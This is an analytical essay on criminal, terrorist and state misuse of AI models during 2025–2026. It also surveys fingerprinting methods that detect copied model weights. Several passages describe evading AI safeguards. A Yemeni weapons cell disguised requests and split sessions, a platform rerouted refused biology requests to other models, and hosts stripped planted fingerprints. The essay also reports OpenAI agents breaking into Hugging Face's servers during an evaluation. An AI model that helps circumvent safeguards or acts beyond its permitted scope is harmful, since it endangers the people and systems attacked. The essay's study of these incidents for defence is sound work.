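In its August 2025 threat report, Anthropic described people using its models to carry out attacks, whereas earlier misusers had mostly asked for advice. Criminals used Claude Code in an extortion campaign against at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, according to HSToday's *Report Details How Cybercriminals Are Exploiting AI for Extortion, Fraud, and Ransomware*.

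The cases were larger a year later. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity between December 2025 and August 2026, all of which involved hosted Claude models.

| Who | What they did | For whom | How they got access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a data-theft group | Searched 1.8 million Android apps for passwords and keys, and took over a terabyte of data from one company | Themselves, for money | Partly with keys stolen from victims |
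| One French-speaking activist | Got into at least 14 of 42 organisations, among them European political parties and media | Himself or herself, for political reasons | Entirely with stolen keys, for a month |
| A Russian-speaking group | Broke into hotel-booking and financial firms, then attacked about 30 AI companies in four days | Themselves, for money | Partly with keys stolen from victims |
| Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates | Searched security products for unknown flaws and targeted about 50 organisations | Unclear, though some of the work matched state priorities | Accounts that Anthropic later banned |
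| A Russian-speaking espionage group | Stole email from governments and drone makers, mainly in Ukraine and Europe | Probably the Russian state | Not described |

These groups used kinds of attack that defenders had seen before, relying on stolen passwords, phishing and devices whose owners had not installed updates. Claude mainly added labour. One ShinyHunters affiliate collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Such a group can use agents to make many more attempts with the same staff.

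The report's cases show that individuals can now run campaigns that Anthropic believes would have needed a skilled team a year earlier. CyberScoop (2026) summarised the report as saying that AI had removed the skill advantage of state hackers over lone criminals, but the evidence doesn't support a claim that strong, because nobody measured how the people in these cases would have done without a model. Anthropic also chose the cases because they were notable, so they are not typical of misuse.

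*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed a broader sample of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Two thirds of them had used Claude to develop malware. Only 54, or 6.5 percent, had used it to move from one machine to another inside a victim's network, which is the sort of work the groups in the table did.

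Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score that added up how threatening the user seemed, how much the model contributed, and how much damage resulted or could have resulted. The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33 percent in the first half of the year to 56 percent in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. They also chose accounts with enough recorded detail to analyse, and people who do more with a model leave more detail.

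Public cases involving open-weight models are much rarer. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team described LameHug, malware that sent requests to a version of Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight model, through Hugging Face's hosting service. The team linked it with moderate confidence to APT28, a group that Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence. The attackers did not run the model themselves, so the host could have cut off their access.

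Kapoor and colleagues' low rating for flaw-finding is now out of date, at least as a judgement about ability, because open-weight models can now build working attacks on browsers. The benefit of new weights is less certain for criminals who already have stolen access to Claude. The weights may be no more capable than Claude, but they are more dependable because no provider can ban the criminals or read their requests. This matters most for long operations, such as the French-speaking activist's month of hacking, which would have ended early if the owners of the stolen keys had noticed and cancelled them.

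### Fraud

A China-based studio ran the largest fraud in Anthropic's report, a network of more than 20 dating apps. The studio advertised the apps as fully human, but about three quarters of the profiles that users saw were AI personas. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 personas talked to at least 25,000 people. Users paid to keep chatting. The studio hired real people for video calls and other tasks that might reassure suspicious users.

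Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages in those two weeks, or nearly 170,000 a day. If a human worker could send 1,000 messages a day, the studio would have needed about 170 workers to replace it. The model mainly made romance fraud cheaper to run, since long before language models existed, criminal gangs were staffing it with large numbers of people, some of them held against their will.

The studio used hosted Claude for the personas, through resellers that rotated its accounts. It also used a small model from another developer to suggest replies for its human workers, and a third model to edit pictures. Anthropic does not say whether either of the last two was open-weight. As a company, the studio is not a non-state actor in the sense used here, although it behaved much like a criminal group.

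The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and no single conversation revealed the deception. Refusals are a weak defence against this kind of fraud because playing a character is not harmful in itself, so other defences, such as app store review, matter more. The studio went to some trouble to hide its payment system from reviewers at Apple's and Google's app stores, which suggests that it took those reviews seriously.

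Another group sold cheap access to "Claude" but secretly passed its customers' requests to a different model. It also stole the customers' login details to sell to other resellers. Some of the customers were trying to get around the official price or Anthropic's regional restrictions.

A new open-weight release probably adds little to this kind of fraud. Anyone can already download models that are good at keeping up a flirtatious chat, which takes much less ability than breaking into a network. A model that was much better at live voice or video might add more, because the dating studio still had to pay people for those.

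### Sexual images of children

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation, finds sexual images of children online and works to have them removed. IWF (2026) found more of these images made with AI in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. The Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) reports 6,310 images in those six months and just over 4,500 in 2025. Most of the images showed girls, and most showed children aged seven to 13.

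Henrys (2026), in *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse material reached record high in 2025*, reports a higher IWF total of 8,029 for 2025, but that total includes videos. All these figures count only what IWF analysts found and assessed, so they would also rise if analysts searched more or the public reported more. They leave out whatever offenders keep on their own devices.

Some of those harmed are identifiable children. Report Remove, a service that helps young people get intimate images of themselves blocked, received 420 reports in the first half of 2026 from children who believed somebody had faked or altered a picture of them, compared with 397 in all of 2025.

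The offenders are private individuals and online groups, with no sign of state involvement. It is usually hard to tell which model made an image, so nobody can reliably divide the totals between open-weight and hosted models. Open-weight models probably account for many of the images. In 2023 the IWF warned that offenders could download everything they needed and produce images offline, with no chance of detection. Offenders also use hosted models. In January 2026 the IWF reported images that users of a dark-web forum said they had made with Grok, xAI's hosted model.

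Of the five threats considered here, this one has the most visible marginal risk from open weights. Offenders could already alter photographs, but it took time and some skill. Kapoor and colleagues note that people can adapt an open image model to produce pictures of a particular person, and that others can then use the result without any expertise. Many of these models run on a laptop or phone. Kapoor and colleagues also warn that the volume of material could overwhelm the police, who have to work out whether a realistic image shows a real child in need of help.

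The next release may still add little risk, because the older models can't be recalled and already do what offenders want. Defenders can do more about the specially adapted versions. The UK has made it illegal to adapt a model for this purpose or pass on an adapted one, and the Free Press Journal reports a maximum sentence of five years for developing one.

### Terrorist groups and lone attackers

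Terrorist groups made effective propaganda long before they had AI. Islamic State was publishing polished videos in several languages in 2014. In November 2023, Tech Against Terrorism said it had collected about 5,000 AI-generated items from terrorist and extremist channels, and described this use of AI as early experimentation. In 2024, supporters of Islamic State published news bulletins with AI-generated presenters. Outsiders could rarely tell which models had produced this material.

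More recent evidence comes mainly from propagandists other than terrorist groups. Anthropic describes nine influence operations that used Claude, run by governments, state media, hired firms, political operators and an exiled opposition movement. Most reached few real people. For example, a French advertising agency published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on some 70 fake news sites, but drew little visible response. In the operations with the largest real audiences, state broadcasters carried the material.

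If the same holds for terrorist groups, their main difficulty is getting people to see their material before platforms remove it, and using a model to write more of it does not solve that. One-to-one recruitment may be different, because it doesn't need a large audience. In another of Anthropic's cases, a China-based operator who did not speak Arabic used Claude to approach people in Syria in their own dialect and to translate their replies live. A terrorist recruiter could do the same with an open-weight model without any provider seeing it.

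The case in Anthropic's report that comes closest to an armed group is a weapons cell in northern Yemen, which used Claude in place of software engineers to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of its requests, but the cell disguised their purpose and spread the work over separate sessions. It test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and asked Claude within hours what had gone wrong. Anthropic doesn't say who employed the cell. The Houthi movement controls most of northern Yemen and acts as a government there, but the United States lists it as a terrorist organisation, so even if the cell were firmly linked to the Houthis, people could disagree about whether it was a state actor.

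Lone attackers have used chatbots as well. A soldier asked ChatGPT about explosives before he blew up a truck outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. OpenAI said the answers contained information already available on the internet. US prosecutors said the man who bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs that May had also consulted an AI chat program about explosives, but they did not publicly name the program. Chatbots may have saved these men some time, but neither case is good evidence that the attacker would have failed without one.

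### Biological weapons

The public record contains no case of a criminal or terrorist group making a biological weapon with a model's help. In 2026, Anthropic published five cases of worrying biological research, all by working scientists who used Claude as a hosted service. Several had state funding or worked in state-linked laboratories. The research included work on making viruses more transmissible, which can help with vaccines but could also produce a more dangerous virus. Anthropic does not claim that any of them meant harm, and it withheld their names and countries.

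A single provider's safeguards may achieve little, as one case shows. Virologists reached Claude through a private platform that got around Anthropic's regional restrictions. When Claude refused their requests, the platform sent them to a competitor's model. Anthropic banned the accounts in May, but the operator was back within days. In a second case, the safeguards worked better, limiting a researcher working on bird flu to Anthropic's weakest models, which Anthropic judged to have given mostly clerical help.

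These people already had training, laboratories and colleagues. Worries about the spread of model weights are usually about people who have none of these, and the best evidence about them comes from an experiment.

### The Hong et al. trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models help beginners with practical laboratory work. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates and had little or no laboratory experience. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, while the rest could use only the internet. Everyone had up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

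The participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a harmless virus of a type used in gene therapy. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from.

| Outcome | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
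| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, among people who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |

On the main outcome, the group with AI models did slightly worse, but so few people finished that this is very weak evidence. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with the models cutting the chance of success by three quarters or making it more than two and a half times as high. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 percent. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

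After the trial, the researchers combined all the tasks in a statistical model. The results suggested that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI models also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps in the procedures. The models probably helped somewhat, though an analysis chosen after the trial is weaker evidence than the planned one.

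The session records suggest that the help was limited because the models made errors that beginners could not spot. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they often recommended the wrong materials or produced faulty DNA sequences. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. People who used the models more were not noticeably more successful at growing cells.

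This is a rare direct measurement of what a model adds, because the control group had full internet access. All the models were closed, but the results are also relevant to open weights because the providers had switched off the separate classifiers that block dangerous requests. Someone with a stolen copy or an equally good open-weight model would be in a similar position.

A real attempt would be harder in some ways, because Hong and colleagues supplied a fully equipped laboratory and the materials, and the participants never had to join the tasks into one process. It would be easier in others, because a determined group could take years, study in its spare time and recruit somebody with training. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

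The results may also not hold for newer models. The participants started with models such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, and got GPT-5 only in August. People can probably now download models about as capable as those, though the gap between open and closed models may be different in biology. Anthropic says its 2025 models were well below the point where they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but that it can no longer say this of its current models. No laboratory trial of similar size appears to have tested beginners with 2026 models.

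### Do skill and materials matter more than information?

Many biosecurity specialists doubt that better information would make much difference, because laboratory work depends on practical skill that people learn from each other and on materials that are hard to get. The usual example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that in the early 1990s had plenty of money, its own laboratories and members with scientific training. It tried several times to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax but is not known to have killed anyone with either. It then turned to the nerve agent sarin and killed more than a dozen people with it on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

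Kapoor and colleagues suggest that information may not be a major barrier to biological attacks, and that intervening at later stages may be more effective. For example, suppliers can check who orders dangerous materials, regardless of which model the customer has been using.

But some of Aum's failures came from mistakes of knowledge or judgement rather than a lack of practical skill. The anthrax it sprayed in Tokyo in 1993 was a practically harmless strain that vets use as a vaccine, a mistake that a competent adviser might have caught. Aum's failure despite its money and scientists suggests that the work is hard, but it failed partly because it lacked advice that a good model could provide. The cult would still have had to ask the right questions and recognise wrong answers, which the participants in Hong and colleagues' trial had trouble doing.

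The trial also weakens the argument from practical skill in one respect. Over half of the beginners who had only the internet managed to grow cells, though specialists had expected them to struggle because the work involves sterile technique and judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Assembling DNA and producing the virus were much harder than expected, and the models' factual errors contributed to the difficulty with DNA assembly. If such errors were the main obstacle, better models would remove it without anyone becoming more skilful. Hong and colleagues mention newer models specialised in biology that make fewer of these errors.

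Another reply is that we learn little from a trial with beginners about attackers who already have the skill. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. Such a person doesn't need a model to explain basic technique, but might use one to save time or fill gaps outside their specialty. All five of Anthropic's cases involved people with this sort of background.

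The disagreement is about which step stops most would-be attackers, and whether written or spoken advice could get them past it. The evidence suggests that mid-2025 models give beginners modest help at most with any one task. The evidence is much weaker for trained people using late-2026 models. Getting materials remains an obstacle for both groups, provided that suppliers check their customers.

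### Why private use of open weights rarely appears in the record

Anthropic has reported nearly all the detailed cases of hacking and fraud, because a company that hosts a model can read suspicious requests and choose to publish what it finds. The developer of an open-weight model cannot see its users' requests in this way. Kapoor and colleagues note that companies hosting particular models know which one a customer is using, but an ordinary cloud provider, which only rents out machines, may not.

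Differences in detection rates can greatly distort the public record. Suppose that criminals use hosted and open-weight models equally often, and that investigators discover one in ten hosted cases but only one in a thousand open-weight cases. The public record would then contain 100 hosted cases for every open-weight one. These rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

Anthropic's own cases show people moving to systems it cannot monitor. A consultant used Claude to build a surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service, but the finished system runs on local models, so banning the consultant's account did not affect it. The weapons cell in Yemen had built a simulation toolkit that works without Claude. A Chinese military researcher ran a private model alongside Claude on an internal network. Anthropic learned of all this only because these people had also used Claude,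 so the report would not include anyone who used only open weights.

Misuse of a local model is sometimes discovered by accident. In August 2025 the security company ESET found ransomware that someone had uploaded to a public malware-scanning site. The ransomware, which ESET named PromptLock, used OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b to write its attack scripts. It was an experiment by researchers at New York University, but ESET initially believed it was the first ransomware of its kind.

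Hidden misuse of downloadable models may not be widespread, because criminals may prefer hosted models, which are more capable and, with a stolen key, free. The Russian-speaking group that attacked 30 AI companies tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased version of Claude, and all of them failed. It probably would not have tried so hard if a model it could download had served just as well. However, the virologists' platform switched to more permissive models whenever Claude refused.

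Anthropic's report may be accurate despite the company's commercial interest in closed models. But other providers don't all publish in the same detail, so much of what the public knows depends on one company's customers and choices. Police could help correct this by reporting which models they find on seized computers.

### Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2

Legitimate users also have reasons to want a model that no provider can switch off or restrict. Hugging Face needed one in July 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into its servers and stolen internal credentials. The company said the agents had carried out the intrusion from start to finish (Axios, *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach*, 2026). Its monitoring system, which uses language models to sort through security alerts, had detected the intrusion.

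The investigators then had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events, some of them decoys. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they first sent the records to leading closed models. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the records contained real attack commands, and they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable.

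Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines. Investigators used it to reconstruct the sequence of events, work out which credentials the intruders had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. The company estimated that this work, done in hours, would usually have taken days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials in the records from leaving the company's systems during the analysis.

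On 16 July, Hugging Face published its account of the attack without knowing which model had carried it out. It suggested either a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that the models were its own and had been taking part in an evaluation. The attacker was therefore neither a criminal nor a state, and the models were closed.

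The marginal-risk test works for benefits too, although Kapoor and colleagues did not design it to weigh benefits against risks. Without GLM-5.2, Hugging Face could have used an older open-weight model or done more of the work by hand. It might also have arranged special access to a closed model in advance. Guru and colleagues mention an Anthropic programme that lets verified security professionals do work its safeguards would otherwise restrict. This could have prevented the blocked requests, but Hugging Face would still have had to send live credentials to another company during a break-in.

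Hugging Face has a commercial interest in open-weight models because distributing them is a large part of its business, but it said the episode was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advised other organisations to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it. A company without suitable machines could rent some, but a cloud provider would then hold its records during the investigation.

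## Testing whether a circulating model is a copy of a known one

An investigator who finds a suspicious model can test whether it derives from a known one. These tests are very accurate when the investigator has the suspicious model's weights. If the model is only available through a website or an API, the tests must rely on its answers and miss many copies. The investigator also needs material from the known model for comparison, so if that model is closed, its developer usually has to help.

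All the tests look for a fingerprint, a feature of a model's weights or behaviour that identifies it. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes natural fingerprints from planted ones. Natural fingerprints arise in ordinary training, so investigators can look for them in any model, even one that leaked years ago. Planted fingerprints help only if the developer added them before the model leaked. Either kind should survive changes to the model, be absent from unrelated models and be hard for outsiders to notice.

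### Comparing the files

The quickest test uses a hash, a short code computed from a file's contents. Identical files have the same hash, but changing a single weight produces a completely different hash. Hugging Face lists a hash for each large file it hosts, so anyone can check a suspicious file against a popular open-weight model in minutes. Developers usually split a large model into many files, so the test can work even if a thief got only some of them, as may have happened at Fireworks.

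A copy can have a different hash from the original, because merely saving the weights in another format changes the hash. Investigators can then compare the number of layers in both models and the size of each matrix (a grid of weights). A match is weak evidence of copying, because many developers reuse published designs. Identical weights are much stronger evidence, because independently trained models would not share whole layers of weights by chance. *SoK* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey and benchmark of fingerprinting methods, describes a tool that counts how many layers have the same structure and weights in both models.

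Further training can change every weight slightly, so investigators may have to measure how close the two models' weights are. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared weights position by position and identified 91.7 percent of related pairs with no false matches. But this comparison fails if someone has reordered a model's internal units, which moves the weights to new positions without changing the model's answers.

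### Comparing weight statistics

Investigators can get around this by comparing statistics that don't depend on the order of the weights. Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, use a measure of how large the weights in each matrix are overall:

strength of a matrix = √(sum of its squared weights)

The same number can be calculated from the matrix's singular values, which describe how strongly the matrix stretches its inputs in different directions, so researchers call it a spectral fingerprint. Reordering the weights does not change the sum.

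Each layer of a typical language model contains seven kinds of matrix. For each kind, Chen and colleagues calculate the strength in every layer, so a model with 28 layers gives a list of 28 numbers. If the other model has more layers, they stretch the shorter list to match by filling in values between the existing ones. They then calculate the correlation between the two lists, which is 1 if the strengths rise and fall together from layer to layer and about 0 if they are unrelated. The final score is the average correlation across the seven kinds.

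The 27 pairs of unrelated models scored 0.31 on average, and none scored above 0.62. Pairs of different-sized models from the same series, such as two Qwen2.5 models, averaged 0.65 and scored at most 0.93. All 20 pairs in which one model was made by further training the other scored at least 0.997. A cut-off anywhere between 0.93 and 0.997 would therefore separate the further-trained pairs from the rest of these pairs.

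The score also stayed at 1.000 after Chen and colleagues rounded the weights to eight or four bits, zeroed up to 30 percent of them, or merged two models. The merging test was easy because both models came from the same base. Zeroing weights also left every matrix the same size, whereas someone who wanted a smaller model might remove whole rows or layers.

Chen and colleagues' second measure shows how far a derivative has moved from its base by comparing the main directions in which their corresponding matrices stretch inputs. For a Llama model with 8 billion weights, it fell from 0.976 after training on 5,200 examples to 0.889 after training on 52,000. But it isn't a reliable measure of training, because rounding another model's weights to four bits lowered it to 0.357.

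Shao and colleagues tested two other weight statistics on 149 models in 1,937 comparisons. At a cut-off where 1 percent of unrelated models would match, the two statistics identified 94.3 and 99.2 percent of the derivatives. Comparing a small group of models with either statistic took less than a minute on two gaming GPUs.

The method behind the 94.3 percent result did much worse on a model that had undergone far more further training. Tang and colleagues applied a version of it to Llama 2 and Llemma, a mathematics model that other researchers had made from Llama 2 with about 700 billion tokens of further training, and measured a similarity of only 0.02. Few thieves could afford that much training, but a large company could. Chen and colleagues did not test their measure on a model with a comparable amount of further training.

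### Comparing how a model computes

Activations are the intermediate numbers a model calculates as it processes a text. An investigator who can run the suspicious model can compare its activations with the known model's. Researchers at first compared them directly, but Tang and colleagues found that this makes unrelated models look alike. The usual measure gave two sets of random numbers a similarity of 0.976, because each set had many more numbers per text than it had texts. A statistical correction reduced this to 0.001, but seven unrelated real models still had an average similarity of 0.69 after the correction. Models with the same designs but random weights averaged 0.46, which suggests that training on similar material makes models' activations more alike.

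Tang and colleagues therefore compare the path a computation takes through the layers:

1. Run both models on the same 200 secret texts. For each text, record the activations of the last token before the first layer (h₀) and after each later one (h₁, h₂ and so on).
2. For each layer, calculate the relative size of its change, |hₙ₊₁ − hₙ| ÷ |hₙ|, how much that differs from the previous layer's, and the total distance from the start, |hₙ₊₁ − h₀|. The bars mean the length of a list of numbers, the square root of the sum of their squares.
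3. Subtract each layer's average over the 200 texts and divide by the overall spread. This leaves the differences between texts.
4. Match layers at the same relative depth and calculate how closely the two models' three numbers agree for each text. The average is the final score, and 0.5 or more counts as a match.

This test correctly classified all 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs of models. Related pairs scored 0.887 on average, and unrelated pairs 0.248. The test also gave the pair Llemma and Llama 2 a score of 0.9995, and identified versions of Llama 2 that other researchers had cut from 7 billion weights to 1.3 billion.

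The test made no errors on 672 unrelated pairs, but its true rate of false matches could still be as high as about 0.4 percent, which would mean some 40 false matches in a search of 10,000 models. The uncertainty is greater than this because the pairs came from only seven model families. None of the models tested had more than about 14 billion weights, and Kimi K3 has 200 times as many.

The texts used in the test have to stay secret, because someone who knows them can train a model to avoid a match. When Tang and colleagues did this, they could push the model's score close to −1 on the texts they had trained against, but it stayed above 0.5 on other texts. An investigator who publishes the texts to prove one case may therefore need new ones for the next case.

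The results also depend on the cut-off score. In Tang and colleagues' test, REEF, an older method that compares activations directly, gave every unrelated pair of models a score above 0.5, so a cut-off of 0.5 would have classed them all as related. Shao and colleagues set a stricter cut-off from the scores of unrelated models, and REEF then found 63.4 percent of derivatives with 1 percent false matches.

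### Planted prompts and replies

If the suspicious model is only available through an API, its developer may have prepared for this by planting a fingerprint. The developer writes some unusual prompts, chooses a reply for each that no other model is likely to give, and trains the model on these pairs before anyone else receives it. A prompt might ask for the harbour master of an invented town, for example, and the reply might be a particular surname. The developer keeps the list secret, and later sends the prompts to the suspicious model and calculates:

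score = number of replies that match ÷ number of prompts

A developer who has planted nothing can search for prompts to which the model already gives a distinctive reply. This is much slower than using weight statistics. In Shao and colleagues' speed test, one such search method, TRAP, took about three hours, while the weight statistics took less than a minute.

Some models have a fingerprint of this kind because of their training data. MiniCPM's developers had trained the Chinese model to read ancient characters on bamboo slips, using scans they had not published. In 2024 a group of Stanford students released Llama3-V, which could also read the characters and made the same mistakes as MiniCPM. The students withdrew their model and acknowledged that they had built on MiniCPM.

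Planted replies often don't survive changes to the model. *EverTracer* (Xu, Han and Xing, 2025) tested two published schemes, and models with either one at first gave 90 to 100 percent of the planted replies. After pruning, models with the HashChain scheme gave 30 to 70 percent, and models with the other scheme gave none. Further training removed HashChain's replies from all four models tested, while the other scheme's results ranged from 0 to 100 percent, depending on the model and the training data.

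### Memorised text

EverTracer, Xu and colleagues' own method, checks whether a model remembers particular texts. Before release, the developer trains the model on about 100 ordinary texts, such as news articles, and trains a separate reference model on 1,000 similar ones. To test a suspicious model, the developer makes ten slightly altered versions of each of the 100 texts by replacing some of the words. A model that remembers a text should find the original much more likely than the altered versions. Written so that a higher number means a stronger memory, the calculation is:

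memory = log-probability of the original − average log-probability of the altered versions

score = memory in the suspicious model − memory in the reference model

A log-probability is the logarithm of the probability a model assigns to a text. It is negative, and closer to zero for more likely texts. Suppose the suspicious model gives an article −50 and its altered versions −80 on average, while the reference model gives −70 and −82. The differences, 30 for the suspicious model and 12 for the reference model, measure each model's memory of the article, and the score is 18, the gap between them. Some originals read more naturally than their altered versions, so any model gives them a higher probability, and subtracting the reference model's result corrects for this. After further training of a Llama 2 model, Xu and colleagues recognised 76 to 79 percent of the texts with this correction and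 12 to 16 percent without it.

The cut-off was set so that at most 5 percent of texts the model had never seen would pass. In unmodified models, 97 to 100 percent of the planted texts passed. The share fell to 13 to 72 percent after pruning and 15 to 98 percent after further training. If each text has a 5 percent chance of passing, even 13 or more passes out of 100 would occur in an unrelated model only about once in 700 tests. That result could support an existing suspicion, but a search of 10,000 models would turn up about 15 unrelated ones that did as well.

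The test needs the probability of every token in a text, which many commercial services don't provide. Investigators who have the weights can calculate these probabilities themselves.

### Statistical tests on ordinary answers

Without a planted fingerprint, investigators can send the same ordinary prompts to both models many times and compare the answers. One method described by Shao and colleagues, Model Equality Testing, uses a standard statistical measure of the difference between two sets of samples. In simplified form:

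difference = similarity within set A + similarity within set B − 2 × similarity between A and B

Each term is an average over pairs of answers. If answers from the same model agree at 40 percent of positions on average and answers from different models agree at 30 percent, the difference is 0.4 + 0.4 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.2. If both sets come from the same model, the difference should be close to zero. To see how large a difference chance could produce, the investigator repeatedly shuffles all the answers into two random groups and recalculates the difference each time. If the real difference is larger than in 99 percent of the shuffles, the models probably aren't the same.

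This method works well for checking whether a hosting company is running the model it advertises. It is much less useful for recognising a modified copy, because a small amount of further training also changes the answers. In Shao and colleagues' benchmark, it did no better than guessing on models that had been trained further.

At a false-match rate of 1 percent, the four methods in the benchmark that used only a model's answers found just 23 to 36 percent of derivatives. If one copy were hidden among 10,000 unrelated models, such a test would produce about 100 false matches and would probably miss the copy. The results were better when the original model had already been trained to follow instructions, as most commercial models have. Even so, a match from these methods is mainly a reason to look for better evidence.

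The studies measured robustness in different ways, so the figures below should only be compared along each row.

| Test | Meaning of the figures | Further training | Rounding the weights | Pruning | Merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix strengths (Chen and colleagues) | Similarity; unrelated models reached at most 0.62 | 0.997 to 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Computation paths (Tang and colleagues) | Average similarity; 0.5 counts as a match | 0.9996 | 0.880 | 0.912 | 0.806 |
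| Memorised text (Xu and colleagues) | Share of texts recognised; up to 5% expected by chance | 15% to 98% | Not tested | 13% to 72% | Still worked when the marked model made up a tenth of the mix |
| Planted replies, HashChain (Xu and colleagues) | Share of replies given | 0% | Not tested | 30% to 70% | Much weaker |
| Ordinary answers (Shao and colleagues) | Chance that a derivative scores above an unrelated model; 50% is guessing | 51% | 59% | Not tested | 57% |

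### When the host wants to hide the model

People make most of these changes for ordinary reasons, such as saving memory, but somebody who runs a stolen model may deliberately try to hide its origin. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) tested ten fingerprinting schemes against a host who has the weights and knows how the scheme works, but not the secret prompts. Against this host, 100 percent of the fingerprint prompts failed to identify the model for eight of the schemes, 94 percent for another and 65 percent for the last. The models generally remained useful to ordinary customers.

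Failing to find a fingerprint through an API is therefore weak evidence that a model is not a copy, at least if the host has a reason to hide copying. Nasery and colleagues tested only methods that rely on a model's answers, not comparisons of weights. A court or regulator that can make a host hand over its files could compare the weights directly and would have much better evidence. The study also left out EverTracer, because it needs token probabilities as well as answers.

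### How often an unrelated model matches by chance

Suppose a developer has planted 20 prompts, and an unrelated model gives each planted reply by chance 1 percent of the time. If the replies are independent, the chance of exactly j matches is:

C(20, j) × 0.01ʲ × 0.99²⁰⁻ʲ

C(20, j) is the number of ways to choose j prompts out of 20. Adding the probabilities for five through 20 matches gives the chance of five or more, about 1.4 in a million. A search of 10,000 unrelated models would produce about 0.014 false positives on average.

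| Matches required | Chance for one unrelated model | Expected false matches among 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 18% | 1,821 |
| 2 or more | 1.7% | 169 |
| 3 or more | 0.10% | 10 |
| 4 or more | 0.0043% | 0.43 |
| 5 or more | 0.00014% | 0.014 |

A stricter requirement also misses more real copies. A pruned copy that still gives each planted reply 30 percent of the time will reach five matches in about 76 percent of tests. The test cannot detect a copy that has lost all the planted replies.

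The calculation assumes that a model's chance matches are independent of each other, which isn't true of real models. Many developers train on the same web pages, so a model that gives one planted reply by chance may be more likely to give others. Tang and colleagues' finding that training makes unrelated models' activations more alike also suggests that the matches aren't independent. The prompts may also resemble each other, so that a model that gives the planted reply to one gives it to several. If somebody publishes the list, later models may learn it from the web.

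A few unusual models can greatly increase the number of false matches. Suppose one in 1,000 unrelated models was trained on data containing similar prompts and replies, and gives each planted reply 30 percent of the time. The average over all models can still be 1 percent. But a search of 10,000 models would include ten such models, and between seven and eight of them would reach five matches. That is over 500 times as many false matches as the simple calculation predicts.

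False matches also come in groups, because thousands of the models on Hugging Face are derivatives of a few popular ones. If one popular model matches by accident, many of its derivatives probably will too, and an investigator could mistake them for independent discoveries.

The best precaution before accusing anyone is to try the prompts on many models known to be unrelated, including some trained on similar data. The cut-off for calling a model a copy should be based on how many matches these unrelated models produce. An investigator who finds a match can also repeat the test with planted prompts not used in the search.

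### The dispute over Pangu and Qwen

In the summer of 2025 Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 72 billion weights. Within days, a group calling itself HonestAGI claimed on GitHub that Huawei had made it from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The group had measured how widely the attention weights vary within each layer of both models, and found a correlation of about 0.93 between the two sets of measurements. It argued that Huawei had "upcycled" Qwen, meaning that it had used the smaller model's weights as the starting point for the larger one and then trained the larger model further.

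Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied this, saying it had developed and trained Pangu on Huawei's own Ascend chips and had not built it by further training another company's model. It acknowledged that some of the code drew on other open-source projects, and said it had credited them as their licences require. Reusing open-source code is not evidence that the weights came from Qwen. On GitHub, someone who appeared to be one of Pangu's developers also argued that HonestAGI's method gave high scores to other pairs of models that nobody had accused of copying.

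Later measurements support that last objection. Chen and colleagues applied the same kind of statistic to their 27 pairs of unrelated models, and five pairs scored 0.927 or more. The highest score, 0.956, was for a model from Meta and one from DeepSeek. Every pair with a shared base model scored at least 0.997. A correlation of about 0.93 is therefore within the range for unrelated models.

This does not show that Pangu was independent, because Huawei could have changed an upcycled model's weights a lot by training it on a very large amount of text. The closest comparison in Chen and colleagues' data may be Mistral 7B and Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model that some researchers suspect Mistral built from Mistral 7B. If they are right, the pair's score of 0.986 on the same statistic means an upcycled model can score much higher than Pangu did, but one uncertain example is weak evidence of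 how much other upcycled models might change.

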